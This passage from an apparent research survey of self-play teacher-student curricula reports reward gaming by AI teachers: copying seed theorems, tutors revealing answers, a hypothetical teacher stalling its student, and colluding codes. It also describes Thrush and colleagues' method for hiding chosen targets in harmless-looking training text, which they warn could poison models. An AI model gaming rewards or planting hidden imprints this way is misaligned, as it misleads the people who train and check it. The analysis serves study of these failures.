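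The comparison in the table can't separate the effects of correctness and diversity, because the difficulty-rewarded teacher's problems had more correct answers than the promotion questions but well under half the diversity. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that a curriculum can work even when many of its answers are wrong, and the student's training method suggests why. The student makes 32 attempts at a problem, and training compares their rewards. If the teacher's answer is wrong and no attempt matches it, the rewards differ only by the small amount given for presenting an answer in the required format, so the problem has little effect. A wrong answer does harm mainly when it matches a mistake the student tends to make. This explanation is inferred from the set-up. If it is right, most of the student's improvement could come from the 20 or so correct problems in a set. Correcting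 the answers in a set and training fresh students on both versions would test this directly.

The two rewards also differ in how strongly they discourage the teacher's errors. A difficulty reward is zero if no attempt matches the teacher's answer, so a teacher that gives a wrong answer usually gets no reward. In SOAR, a senseless problem gets the same reward as the 63 others in its set. Training can discourage senseless problems only if sets with more of them tend to get lower rewards, which is a weak signal.

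Even so, SOAR's students improved without the kind of validity filter that Pu and colleagues found essential. Pu and colleagues' teachers could earn reward from unpredictable programs, but SOAR's teacher should earn about zero for a set containing only unusable problems. Rewarding measured improvement can apparently partly replace a filter, at least over the short training runs that SOAR uses.

### A teacher that stays below the threshold

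Resetting the student changes what the teacher could gain from looking ahead, because the teacher can be rewarded for the same improvement at every step until a promotion raises the student's starting point. If the student kept everything it learned, the rewards would add up to its final score minus its first, so the teacher could be rewarded for each improvement only once.

A teacher that maximized only its own long-term reward would hold the student back, as a comparison of two imaginary teachers over 200 steps shows. The first always writes problems that produce a gain of 0.009, just under the promotion threshold, so it earns 1.8 in total and its student is never promoted. The second finds problems that produce a gain of 0.012 and uses them for three steps, which triggers a promotion. It then takes 47 steps, with an average reward of zero, to find problems that help the improved student.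 After four such cycles, its student has been promoted four times, but the teacher has earned only 0.144, less than a tenth of the first teacher's total.

SOAR's training gives the teacher no reason to do this, because each set competes only with the other three from the same step. The teacher's training method, called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), credits a set with its own reward minus the average reward of the others:

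| Set | Gain | Average gain of the other three | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.006 | 0.014 | −0.008 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.013 | −0.004 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0 |
| D | 0.021 | 0.009 | +0.012 |

Training makes problems like those in set B less likely, even though they would have kept the student below the threshold, and makes problems like those in set D more likely, even though they help trigger a promotion. After a promotion, all four sets at the next step start from the same improved student. Their rewards may all be lower, but the comparison between sets removes any drop they share, so training never penalizes the problems that caused the promotion for lowering later rewards. The third of the three premises about credit therefore fails.

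No one has observed a SOAR teacher holding back its student. The reward curve that Sundaram and colleagues publish for one HARP run shows the opposite. The reward rose between steps 18 and 27, fell after a promotion, and rose again between steps 80 and 86 until another promotion. In a variant where the teacher wrote the question and the answer in separate turns, the reward soon levelled off and no run got beyond one promotion. A teacher holding back its student would produce a similar curve, but these teachers were probably just weaker, since they also had one-step training and fresh students did worse on their problems.

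The incentive could return if the teacher's training added up rewards across steps, or if an outer loop kept the teachers with the highest total reward. Sundaram and colleagues instead chose their settings by how well the student did on all the hard training problems, which favours promotion. Noise would also make the threshold harder to stay under. A teacher aiming for 0.009 would sometimes exceed 0.01 by chance, so it would have to aim lower.

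### Comparing gradients instead of training students

SOAR needs 16 student trainings per step and gets only four rewards from them. *CompassPlay* predicts the value of each problem without any trial training. The developer first chooses reference problems that represent what the student should learn. Let L(θ) be the student's loss on their correct solutions, which is lower when the student finds those solutions more likely. Let g_ref be the gradient of that loss, and g the gradient of the student's loss on a solution to the teacher's new problem. A small training step of size η on the new problem changes the student's parameters to

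θ_new = θ − ηg

For a small change in θ, the change in L is approximately its gradient multiplied by the change:

L(θ_new) ≈ L(θ) + g_ref · (θ_new − θ) = L(θ) − η g · g_ref

The predicted improvement on the reference problems is therefore

L(θ) − L(θ_new) ≈ η g · g_ref = η ‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. CompassPlay rewards the teacher with the cosine alone:

cos φ = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

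This is 1 if practice on the new problem moves the student in exactly the direction that helps with the reference problems, 0 if it makes no difference to them, and negative if it makes the student worse at them. Suppose the student has two parameters and g_ref is (3, 4).

| Problem | Gradient g | g · g_ref | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 |
| B | (6, 0) | 18 | 0.6 |
| C | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 |

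PACE measures only the size of the student's change, so it would rank C above A, even though C doesn't help with the reference problems. The cosine ranks A first, but according to the formula, one step on B would help more than one step on A, because B's gradient is six times as long.

CompassPlay leaves out the gradient's length because a gradient can grow longer without pointing in a better direction, and a teacher rewarded for the full product could exploit that. In a comparison with one run of each, rewarding the cosine led to 58.3% accuracy on coding tests and 48.1% on mathematics, against 56.0% and 45.2% for the full product. However, the cosine also gives the teacher full reward for a problem with a tiny but well-aligned gradient, from which the student learns almost nothing. CompassPlay limits this by giving the teacher the cosine only for problems that the student solves in some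 but not all of its eight attempts.

The cosine predicts improvement rather than measures it, so under the frozen-student test it falls in the same category as difficulty and regret. The prediction also assumes that the student takes a plain gradient step on a correct solution, but the real student trains by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

In the main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was both teacher and student in *Absolute Zero*'s coding set-up. The teacher never saw the reference set, which was 32 mathematics problems with correct solutions. The figures are average accuracies late in training.

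| Teacher's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours for 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the student trains | 55.0% | 48.0% | 70 |
| Difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% | 71 |
| Cosine | 58.4% | 50.4% | 95 |

The first row is from a single run, and each of the others is an average of three runs. The 2.7-point gain in mathematics is about as large as the variation between the cosine runs, so it is less certain than the 1.5-point gain in coding. CompassPlay also had 32 worked mathematics solutions to guide it, which the difficulty reward did not. When both used 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by about 1 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

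CompassPlay also did far better than SOAR in this set-up, but that comparison rests on a single run of 20 steps. No public version of SOAR was available, so CompassPlay's developers wrote their own, with five listed departures from the original. The student trained with this version finished at 42.2% in coding and 33.2% in mathematics, below the untrained model's 46.6% and 40.5%. This decline may be due more to the reimplementation than to improvement rewards. The difference in compute is easier to trust, because it follows from the 16 student trainings. Each SOAR step took about 5.5 GPU-hours, and each CompassPlay step about half an hour.

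### Copies of the seed

CompassPlay's second experiment used the 3,323 Lean theorems of Bailey and colleagues, with separate models as teacher and student. The teacher received a theorem that the student had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a new one. The reference gradient came from the student's proof of the seed rather than from an outside set of reference solutions.

The teacher could therefore earn a high reward by copying the seed, because a copy has the same proof, so its gradient points in almost the same direction and the cosine is close to 1. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies, sharing more than 80% of their tokens with the seed. A check at iteration 39 found that 77.5% of the theorems were identical to their seeds except for the names of theorems and variables. With a difficulty reward, the share of near-copies had fallen below 1% by iteration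 40.

Bailey and colleagues' original design partly protected against this, because their teacher saw theorems the student had not proved. If the teacher copied one, the student would usually have failed it again, and the teacher would have earned nothing. CompassPlay had to use solved theorems because it needed a proof to compute the reference gradient.

The remedy multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor:

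reward = cos φ × (1 − J)

J is the number of distinct tokens that the new theorem and the seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and a J of 0.9 now earns 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and a J of 0.3 earns 0.35. With this factor, near-copies stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to the end. The factor compares only the wording, so a teacher could in principle still restate the same theorem in different notation.

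Each version ran once. Between iterations 15 and 115, the student whose teacher's reward used both factors had proved on average 13.6 more theorems than the student whose teacher was rewarded for difficulty. With the cosine alone, the student was 3.1 theorems ahead, and with novelty alone it was 7.9 behind. These differences are small out of 3,323 theorems. By iteration 150, the student trained with both factors had proved 2,031 theorems, and the student of the difficulty-rewarded teacher had proved 2,010. The first student had reached 2,010 by iteration 93, using 40% fewer GPU-hours, but progress is slow by that stage, so a lead of a few theorems saves a lot of time.

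Copying was also a problem in SOAR's early trials, where a teacher given sample questions often collapsed into repeating them. This is one reason SOAR's final prompt contains no sample questions. In CompassPlay's coding experiment, the teacher didn't see the reference problems, and the reward needed no novelty factor.

### Tutors that reveal the answer

A teacher that converses with its student can earn reward even more directly, by stating the answer. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher (the "tutor") to help a simulated student with a mathematics problem. The student is a language model whose parameters never change. After the conversation, it attempts the same problem again with the whole conversation in its context. Any improvement therefore comes from the text of the conversation, which can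 include the answer.

To discourage this, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had another language model judge whether the teacher gave away the solution and whether it was helpful. If s is the student's solve rate after the conversation, the teacher's reward is

s if every judgement is favourable

s − λ otherwise

where λ is a penalty that the developer chooses. Suppose the student solves the problem 90% of the time after being told the answer and 60% of the time after good hints. With λ = 0, telling earns 0.9 and hinting 0.6. With λ = 0.2, telling still earns more, 0.7 against 0.6. Hinting becomes the better choice only when λ is greater than 0.3, the difference between the two solve rates. The right penalty therefore depends on how much telling helps, which varies between problems and students.

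The table gives results on 500 new problems. The gain is the rise in the student's solve rate, in percentage points.

| Teacher | Gain | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled the rate at which the teacher gave away solutions, and that teacher had the highest gain of all the trained ones. Teachers with a low penalty also learned to almost give away solutions, for example by asking the student "2+3=?" when the sum was the answer. The trade-off is clear at the two ends of the table but inconsistent in the middle, where λ = 1.25 did better than λ = 1.0 on both measures. Some of these differences are probably chance variation between training runs.

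In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) instead test the student on a new variant of the problem, with different numbers or a different story. They replace every message from the teacher with the word "(hidden)", so the student can use only what it wrote itself. The answer to the original problem doesn't solve the variant, so the teacher no longer raises its reward by telling the student that answer.

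After training, the teacher still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, and its student gained about as much as with a teacher that did so less often. Macina and colleagues explain that handing over the solution no longer helped but did not lower the reward either, so training did not remove it. They therefore gave the teacher a fixed penalty, whatever the student gained, if it stated something false or handed over the solution. This reduced the rate of handing over solutions to 31%, and the student achieved 25% of the possible improvement, compared with 23% without the penalty. These figures come from one run of each version with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. A 27-billion-parameter teacher handed over the solution in 9% of conversations, the same as before training.

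These percentages depend heavily on who is judging and how. The same untrained model gave away 29% of solutions in the 2025 test and 93% in the 2026 test, which also counted leaving the student only a trivial step as giving away the solution. *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took the more direct approach of blocking any message that contained the final answer, though partial solutions could still get through.

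The 27-billion-parameter teacher of Macina and colleagues also shows that when an episode ends affects what a teacher learns. After training, it asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0%, and stopped asking them to work independently. Macina and colleagues point out that the benefits of independent work appear over several problems, while the teacher's episode ends after one. If the reward covered a series of problems, the teacher could be rewarded for letting students work independently.

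## What the student takes away besides a higher score

SOAR's reward depends only on the student's score, but training on the teacher's problems can change any of the student's parameters. Two sets of problems could earn the teacher the same reward but differ in their other effects on the student. A developer may want some of these effects and reward the teacher for them, while others are unintended.

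### A picture in the weights

*Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how precisely training data can control a student. The teacher (the "generator") was a 1-billion-parameter language model that paraphrased Wikipedia articles. In one experiment, the student was GPT-2, an older language model, which was trained on the paraphrases in the ordinary way, by predicting each next token. The teacher earned more reward when a small patch of the student's weights matched a picture more closely.

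Each round of this experiment used 98,304 paraphrases. A single reward for the whole set, like SOAR's, would tell the teacher almost nothing about which of them had helped, so Thrush and colleagues gave each text its own reward. They multiply text i's contribution to the student's training loss by a number wᵢ. All these numbers equal 1, so training goes on as usual. Afterwards they compute

rᵢ = ∂Φ/∂wᵢ, evaluated where every w is 1

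where Φ is the trained student's score on whatever the developer has chosen. The reward rᵢ is the rate at which that score would rise if text i counted slightly more. To find it, the algorithm traces the effect of each text back through all the student's updates, including its effect on how the student responded to later texts.

In a small example, the developer wants one of the student's parameters to be as high as possible, and the student takes a single training step on two texts. Text A raises the parameter by 0.3 and text B lowers it by 0.1, so the step raises it by 0.2. A shared reward would give both texts 0.2, while individual rewards give A 0.3 and B −0.1, which encourages texts like A and discourages texts like B. For a single plain gradient step, each individual reward is the same product of two gradients that CompassPlay's reward is derived from.

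The picture was a QR code of 21 × 21 squares, each matched to one weight in GPT-2's output layer. A square's colour depended on whether training had raised or lowered its weight, so reading the code requires the weights from both before and after training. After the teacher had trained for 200 rounds, 96 steps of ordinary training on its paraphrases produced a code that scans. Because the experiment was so large, Thrush and colleagues ran it only once, without a separate test on new articles.

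They did run such tests with a smaller picture, the number 67 drawn in 42 weights. The version of the method that traced each text's effect through all 96 of the student's steps got all 42 right, on its second attempt and with a different sample of articles. Versions that traced only 1 or 8 steps made mistakes.

The result also depended on the student's optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, a common choice for language models, also divides by a running measure of how large that parameter's gradients have been. If the gradient is 100 for one parameter and 1 for another, plain gradient descent moves the first 100 times as far, while Adam's first step moves both about equally. The same text therefore changes the student differently under each optimizer. Teachers mostly succeeded when their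 rewards came from a student trained with Adam, and mostly failed when the student was trained with plain gradient descent. Thrush and colleagues prove that their rewards approximate the right signal for the whole set of texts, but the proof assumes plain gradient descent, so it can't explain why Adam did better.

They also tried targets other than pictures. The table describes what the teachers wrote by the end of training, when their prompt still asked only for a paraphrase of an English article.

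| Target for the trained student | What the teacher wrote |
|---|---|
| The number 67 in 42 weights | Mostly coherent paraphrases |
| Smaller weights in the output layer | Near gibberish, loosely related to the article |
| Better prediction of Spanish stories | Stories in Spanish |
| Better prediction of one 32-character identifier | The identifier, followed by unrelated algebra |

A reader could guess the last two targets from the texts. The paraphrases that produced the 67 contain some odd phrases and factual errors, but nothing that suggests a number.

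For the language targets, Thrush and colleagues also checked whether the texts worked on a second student. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on 10 million tokens, mostly from the Spanish teacher, reduced the intended student's perplexity on Spanish test passages from 204 to 31. For the second student, a sister model that played no part in the teacher's training, it fell from 163 to 20. Texts from a teacher trained with plain gradient descent also reduced perplexity, to 54 for the intended student and 34 for the second, even though that teacher had not learned to write in Spanish.

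The researchers chose all these targets, so the experiments show how much training data can change in a student, not what a teacher tends to do when rewarded for a mathematics score. The teacher also had unusual help, because its rewards came from exact gradients through a student with known starting weights. With a shared reward like SOAR's, a precise imprint would be far harder for the teacher to find. Thrush and colleagues warn that someone could use their method to poison training data, giving a model a chosen bias through texts that look harmless. In the case of the 67, reading a sample of the texts would probably not have revealed the target.

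### Learning the wrong odds

Much of a curriculum's purpose is to show the student some situations more often than they occur in real use, but the student also learns from the curriculum how common those situations are. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this mismatch between training and real-use frequencies curriculum-induced covariate shift, and work out when it does harm, in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

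In one of their experiments, the student goes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct on each level, and the student can't see which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana and 0 for a wrong choice. The apple is correct on 70% of levels. The first row of the table shows the average rewards at that rate, and the other rows show them for two curricula in which the apple is correct more often.

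| Levels where the apple is correct | Always eating the apple | Always eating the banana |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 77% | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 85% | 2.55 | 1.5 |

At the true rate, the student should eat the banana. But if 85% of the curriculum's levels are apple levels, the student does best on the curriculum by eating the apple. It then averages 2.1 in real use, when it could have averaged 3.0. Its curriculum score would not reveal the problem, because no other choice scores higher there.

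Choosing levels by regret can skew the proportions of apple and banana levels. A student that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and none on banana levels, so the curriculum favours apple levels. If the student switches to apples, its regret on banana levels becomes 10, and the curriculum favours those instead. Under prioritized level replay (PLR), the share of apple levels varied widely, and students did worse than those trained on random levels. When Jiang and colleagues fixed the share of apple levels at 70% and let PLR choose only the rooms, students learned to eat the banana and managed levels with more rooms.

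The skew would be harmless if a sign in the last room named the correct fruit, because the student could follow the sign whatever the odds. More generally, Jiang and colleagues show that as long as the curriculum includes every kind of level that occurs in real use, changing how often each kind appears alters the best policy only through features that the student can't work out from what it has seen. Even a fully trained student can have the wrong odds here, whereas in the earlier example of the T-shaped maze, which also had a hidden feature, regret failed because the teacher never moved on.

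In a second experiment, race tracks had invisible black ice on a share of the road that varied by track and averaged about 6%. After training, students drove the Formula 1 tracks with different amounts of ice. The table gives their average returns over ten runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | PLR | PLR, ice at its true rate | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
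| 40% of the road | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of the road | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

PLR's students met less ice than students trained on random tracks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that clear tracks allow higher returns, which leaves more room for regret. A curriculum that sought out difficulty would probably have favoured icy tracks and produced a driver that is too cautious, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict from difficulty alone.

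Drawing the ice at its true rate removes the bias, but the student then gets little practice on very icy roads. SAMPLR, the method in the last column, lets the curriculum choose icy tracks and corrects what the student learns from them. At every step, a second simulator copies the car's position and motion and redraws the ice ahead, using the true odds given the road so far. The student learns from what happens in this second simulator. The expected share of ice ahead is about 6% at the start of a track and 31% after 20 stretches of road, 10 of them icy, so the student learns to be cautious only when it has evidence of ice.

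SAMPLR requires a simulator that can start from any given state and an estimate of how common ice really is. Without that estimate, a developer can't tell which way the curriculum has skewed the student's expectations. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, a later thesis by the project's leader, treats biased data as the general tradeoff for a curriculum's benefits.

### Students that stop improving

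Long training can also leave a student less able to learn. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, looked for signs of this in Kinetix, a large family of two-dimensional physics tasks built from shapes, joints and thrusters. Most of their students trained with PLR for 2 billion steps. The researchers tracked four things besides the score:

- the size of the network's weights. Adding 0.01 to a weight of 1 changes it by 1%, but the same update changes a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.
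- the effective rank of its internal representations, which is the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of their variation. If three directions account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5%, the effective rank is 2.
- how similar the representations of different situations are to one another.
- how well the student's predicted returns rank situations, compared with the returns it actually gets.

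PLR's students earned higher returns than students trained on random levels, but their representations were more alike and their predictions ranked situations less accurately. In the most complex version of Kinetix, the weights of PLR's students grew most, their effective rank fell most sharply late in training, and their predictions lost the most accuracy.

In that version, levels kept high regret scores even though the students rarely solved them and p(1 − p) was low. Obando-Ceron and colleagues interpret this as the curriculum continuing to prioritize levels that could no longer benefit the student. But the scores they plot are positive value loss, and the paper lists the other common regret estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, as PLR's default for choosing levels. The plotted scores may therefore not be the ones that set the priorities.

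They then tried several fixes to the student without changing the curriculum rule. The two that worked best were weight clipping and HL-Gauss. Weight clipping keeps the weights in the part of the network that predicts returns within a fixed limit. With HL-Gauss, the student predicts a return as probabilities over 51 ranges instead of as a single number, which limits how much a single large error can change the network. On the most complex tasks, clipping accounted for most of the benefit, and adding HL-Gauss did not consistently improve the results.

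With both repairs, students solved more tasks and earned higher returns under PLR, ACCEL and selection by p(1 − p). The difference was clearest in a longer run on the simplest tasks. Between 2 and 5 billion steps, the unrepaired student's return fell and its weights kept growing, while the repaired student continued to improve. Scores at 2 billion steps would not have shown that the unrepaired student had almost stopped learning.

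Obando-Ceron and colleagues state that the comparison with random levels does not establish that PLR caused the decline, and that the success of clipping does not prove that large weights caused it. The repairs also helped students trained on random levels, so at least part of the problem is probably common to long reinforcement learning runs. The effective rank is also hard to interpret, since on the simpler tasks the repaired students ended with a lower rank and higher returns. All the evidence comes from one family of tasks and one training algorithm, PPO.

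The repairs also changed the curriculum. The rule for choosing levels stayed the same, but its scores depend on the student, so the repaired student received different levels. When two teaching methods produce different results, some of the difference may therefore come from the condition of each method's student during training.

### Whether a lesson works on other students

A teacher trained with one student may find lessons that work only on that student. Such, Rawal and colleagues (2019) designed the method in *Generative Teaching Networks* to avoid this. Their teacher (the "generator") creates images, and the student trains on them for a few steps and is then tested on real images. The algorithm passes gradients from the test result back through the student's whole training and into the teacher. Each round begins with a new student, with random starting weights and a network design drawn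 from a set of options, so the teacher can't rely on the quirks of any one student.

With handwritten digits, students learned more in 32 steps from the teacher's images than from real ones. The teacher's images were recognisable as digits but did not look realistic. For CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles, people could not recognise the teacher's images, but students still learned faster from them than from real photographs.

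The teacher's CIFAR-10 images also worked on network designs that the teacher had never trained with. Such and colleagues used this to search for good designs, training each candidate for 128 steps on the teacher's images instead of running a long training on photographs. The rankings from short and long runs agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.36, or 0.56 among the better half of the candidates. Still, the best of 800 candidates had an error of 3.84% after full training, against 3.88% for a search that used real photographs and took 15 times as long. In *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning*, Ferreira (2025) later reported learned environments that train reinforcement learning agents across a range of training settings.

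These images and the paraphrases of Thrush and colleagues suggest that readability is a poor guide to how data will affect a model. Many different networks can learn from the CIFAR-10 images even though people can't read them, and the paraphrases encode a picture while reading like normal text.

In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017), the teacher and student settled on a code. The teacher knows a concept, such as the position of a rectangle or the property "red", and gives examples one at a time to the student, which guesses the concept. The student's parameters stay fixed during a lesson, but the researchers can train either network between lessons to reduce the student's error.

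If the teacher and student networks train together, they can succeed with any code they share. In a hypothetical example, a teacher conveying a rectangle with corners at (1, 2) and (4, 6) might flip every sign and send the points (−1, −2) and (−4, −6). A student trained with this teacher flips them back and gets the rectangle exactly right. A new student expects points from inside the rectangle, so it draws the rectangle in the wrong place. The original pair's perfect score does not reveal this problem.

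Milli and colleagues prevented such codes by changing the order of training. They first trained the student on random examples of each concept, then froze it and trained the teacher to choose examples for it. Because this student had learned from points inside the rectangle, the teacher learned to give points close to two opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do.

For concepts such as "red", a sensible teacher picks two pictures with nothing else in common, perhaps a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. The teacher trained on a frozen student did this 87% of the time and the jointly trained teacher never did, while randomly chosen pairs met this criterion 36% of the time. For groups of animals, the equivalent strategy is to pick two species whose smallest shared group is the one being taught. The teacher trained on a frozen student always did this, and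 the jointly trained one did it at most 20% of the time.

Freezing the student, so that it can't keep adapting to the teacher, seems to be essential. When Milli and colleagues first trained the student on random examples and then trained both networks together, the teacher's examples were no easier to interpret than with joint training from the start.

Researchers who study machine teaching call such codes coding tricks, or collusion, and have proposed formal rules to exclude them. One rule requires the student to find the concept even when someone adds more correct examples to the teacher's. The sign-flipping pair breaks this rule. Given the extra point (2, 3), which is inside the rectangle, the student flips it to (−2, −3) and stretches its guess to include it. If the teacher had given the true corners, the extra point would change nothing. Jiang and colleagues see a connection between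 such codes and the black ice problem. They describe SAMPLR as an adaptation of a method that stops cooperating agents from forming private conventions.

A more practical check is to give the teacher's material to a student that took no part in the teacher's training. If it learns as much as the original student did, the benefit doesn't depend on a code that the pair developed. Repeating the test with several new students also shows whether the first result was luck.

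A fresh student with the same starting weights is still a limited test. SOAR's fresh students were new copies of the model its teacher had trained with, so their gains don't show that a different model would benefit. Thrush and colleagues likewise used paraphrases to produce their picture in a fresh copy of GPT-2. They did not report whether the picture appears in a model with other weights, so it is unclear how closely the effect depends on the student's starting point.

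Failure with a different student also needs careful interpretation. If the original student solves half of the teacher's problems and a stronger model solves all of them, the stronger model will learn nothing, even though the problems are good. A fairer test lets the teacher adapt to the new student, as Lewandowski and colleagues did, or compares the teacher's problems with ordinary ones that the new student finds equally hard.

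Neither kind of student would reveal the wrong odds, because any student trained on the skewed levels would learn them. Researchers would need to test a student on levels drawn at their real frequencies to detect those odds, and train it further to detect whether it has stopped learning.

Milli and colleagues also tested their teacher on people, who are very different from the original student. For concepts such as "red", people classified 76% of new pictures correctly after seeing the teacher's examples and 71% after random ones. In a harder task, people saw two lines and judged which other lengths belonged to the same group. They got 18% of the groups entirely right with the teacher's examples and 8% with random ones. Neither test used examples from the jointly trained teacher, so the results don't show how much the training order helped people.

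The low scores in the line task seem to come from different assumptions about the number of clusters. The teacher gave one line from each of two separate clusters of lengths, which suited a student that had learned to expect two. Many people apparently expected one cluster and concluded that lines of in-between length also belonged to the group.
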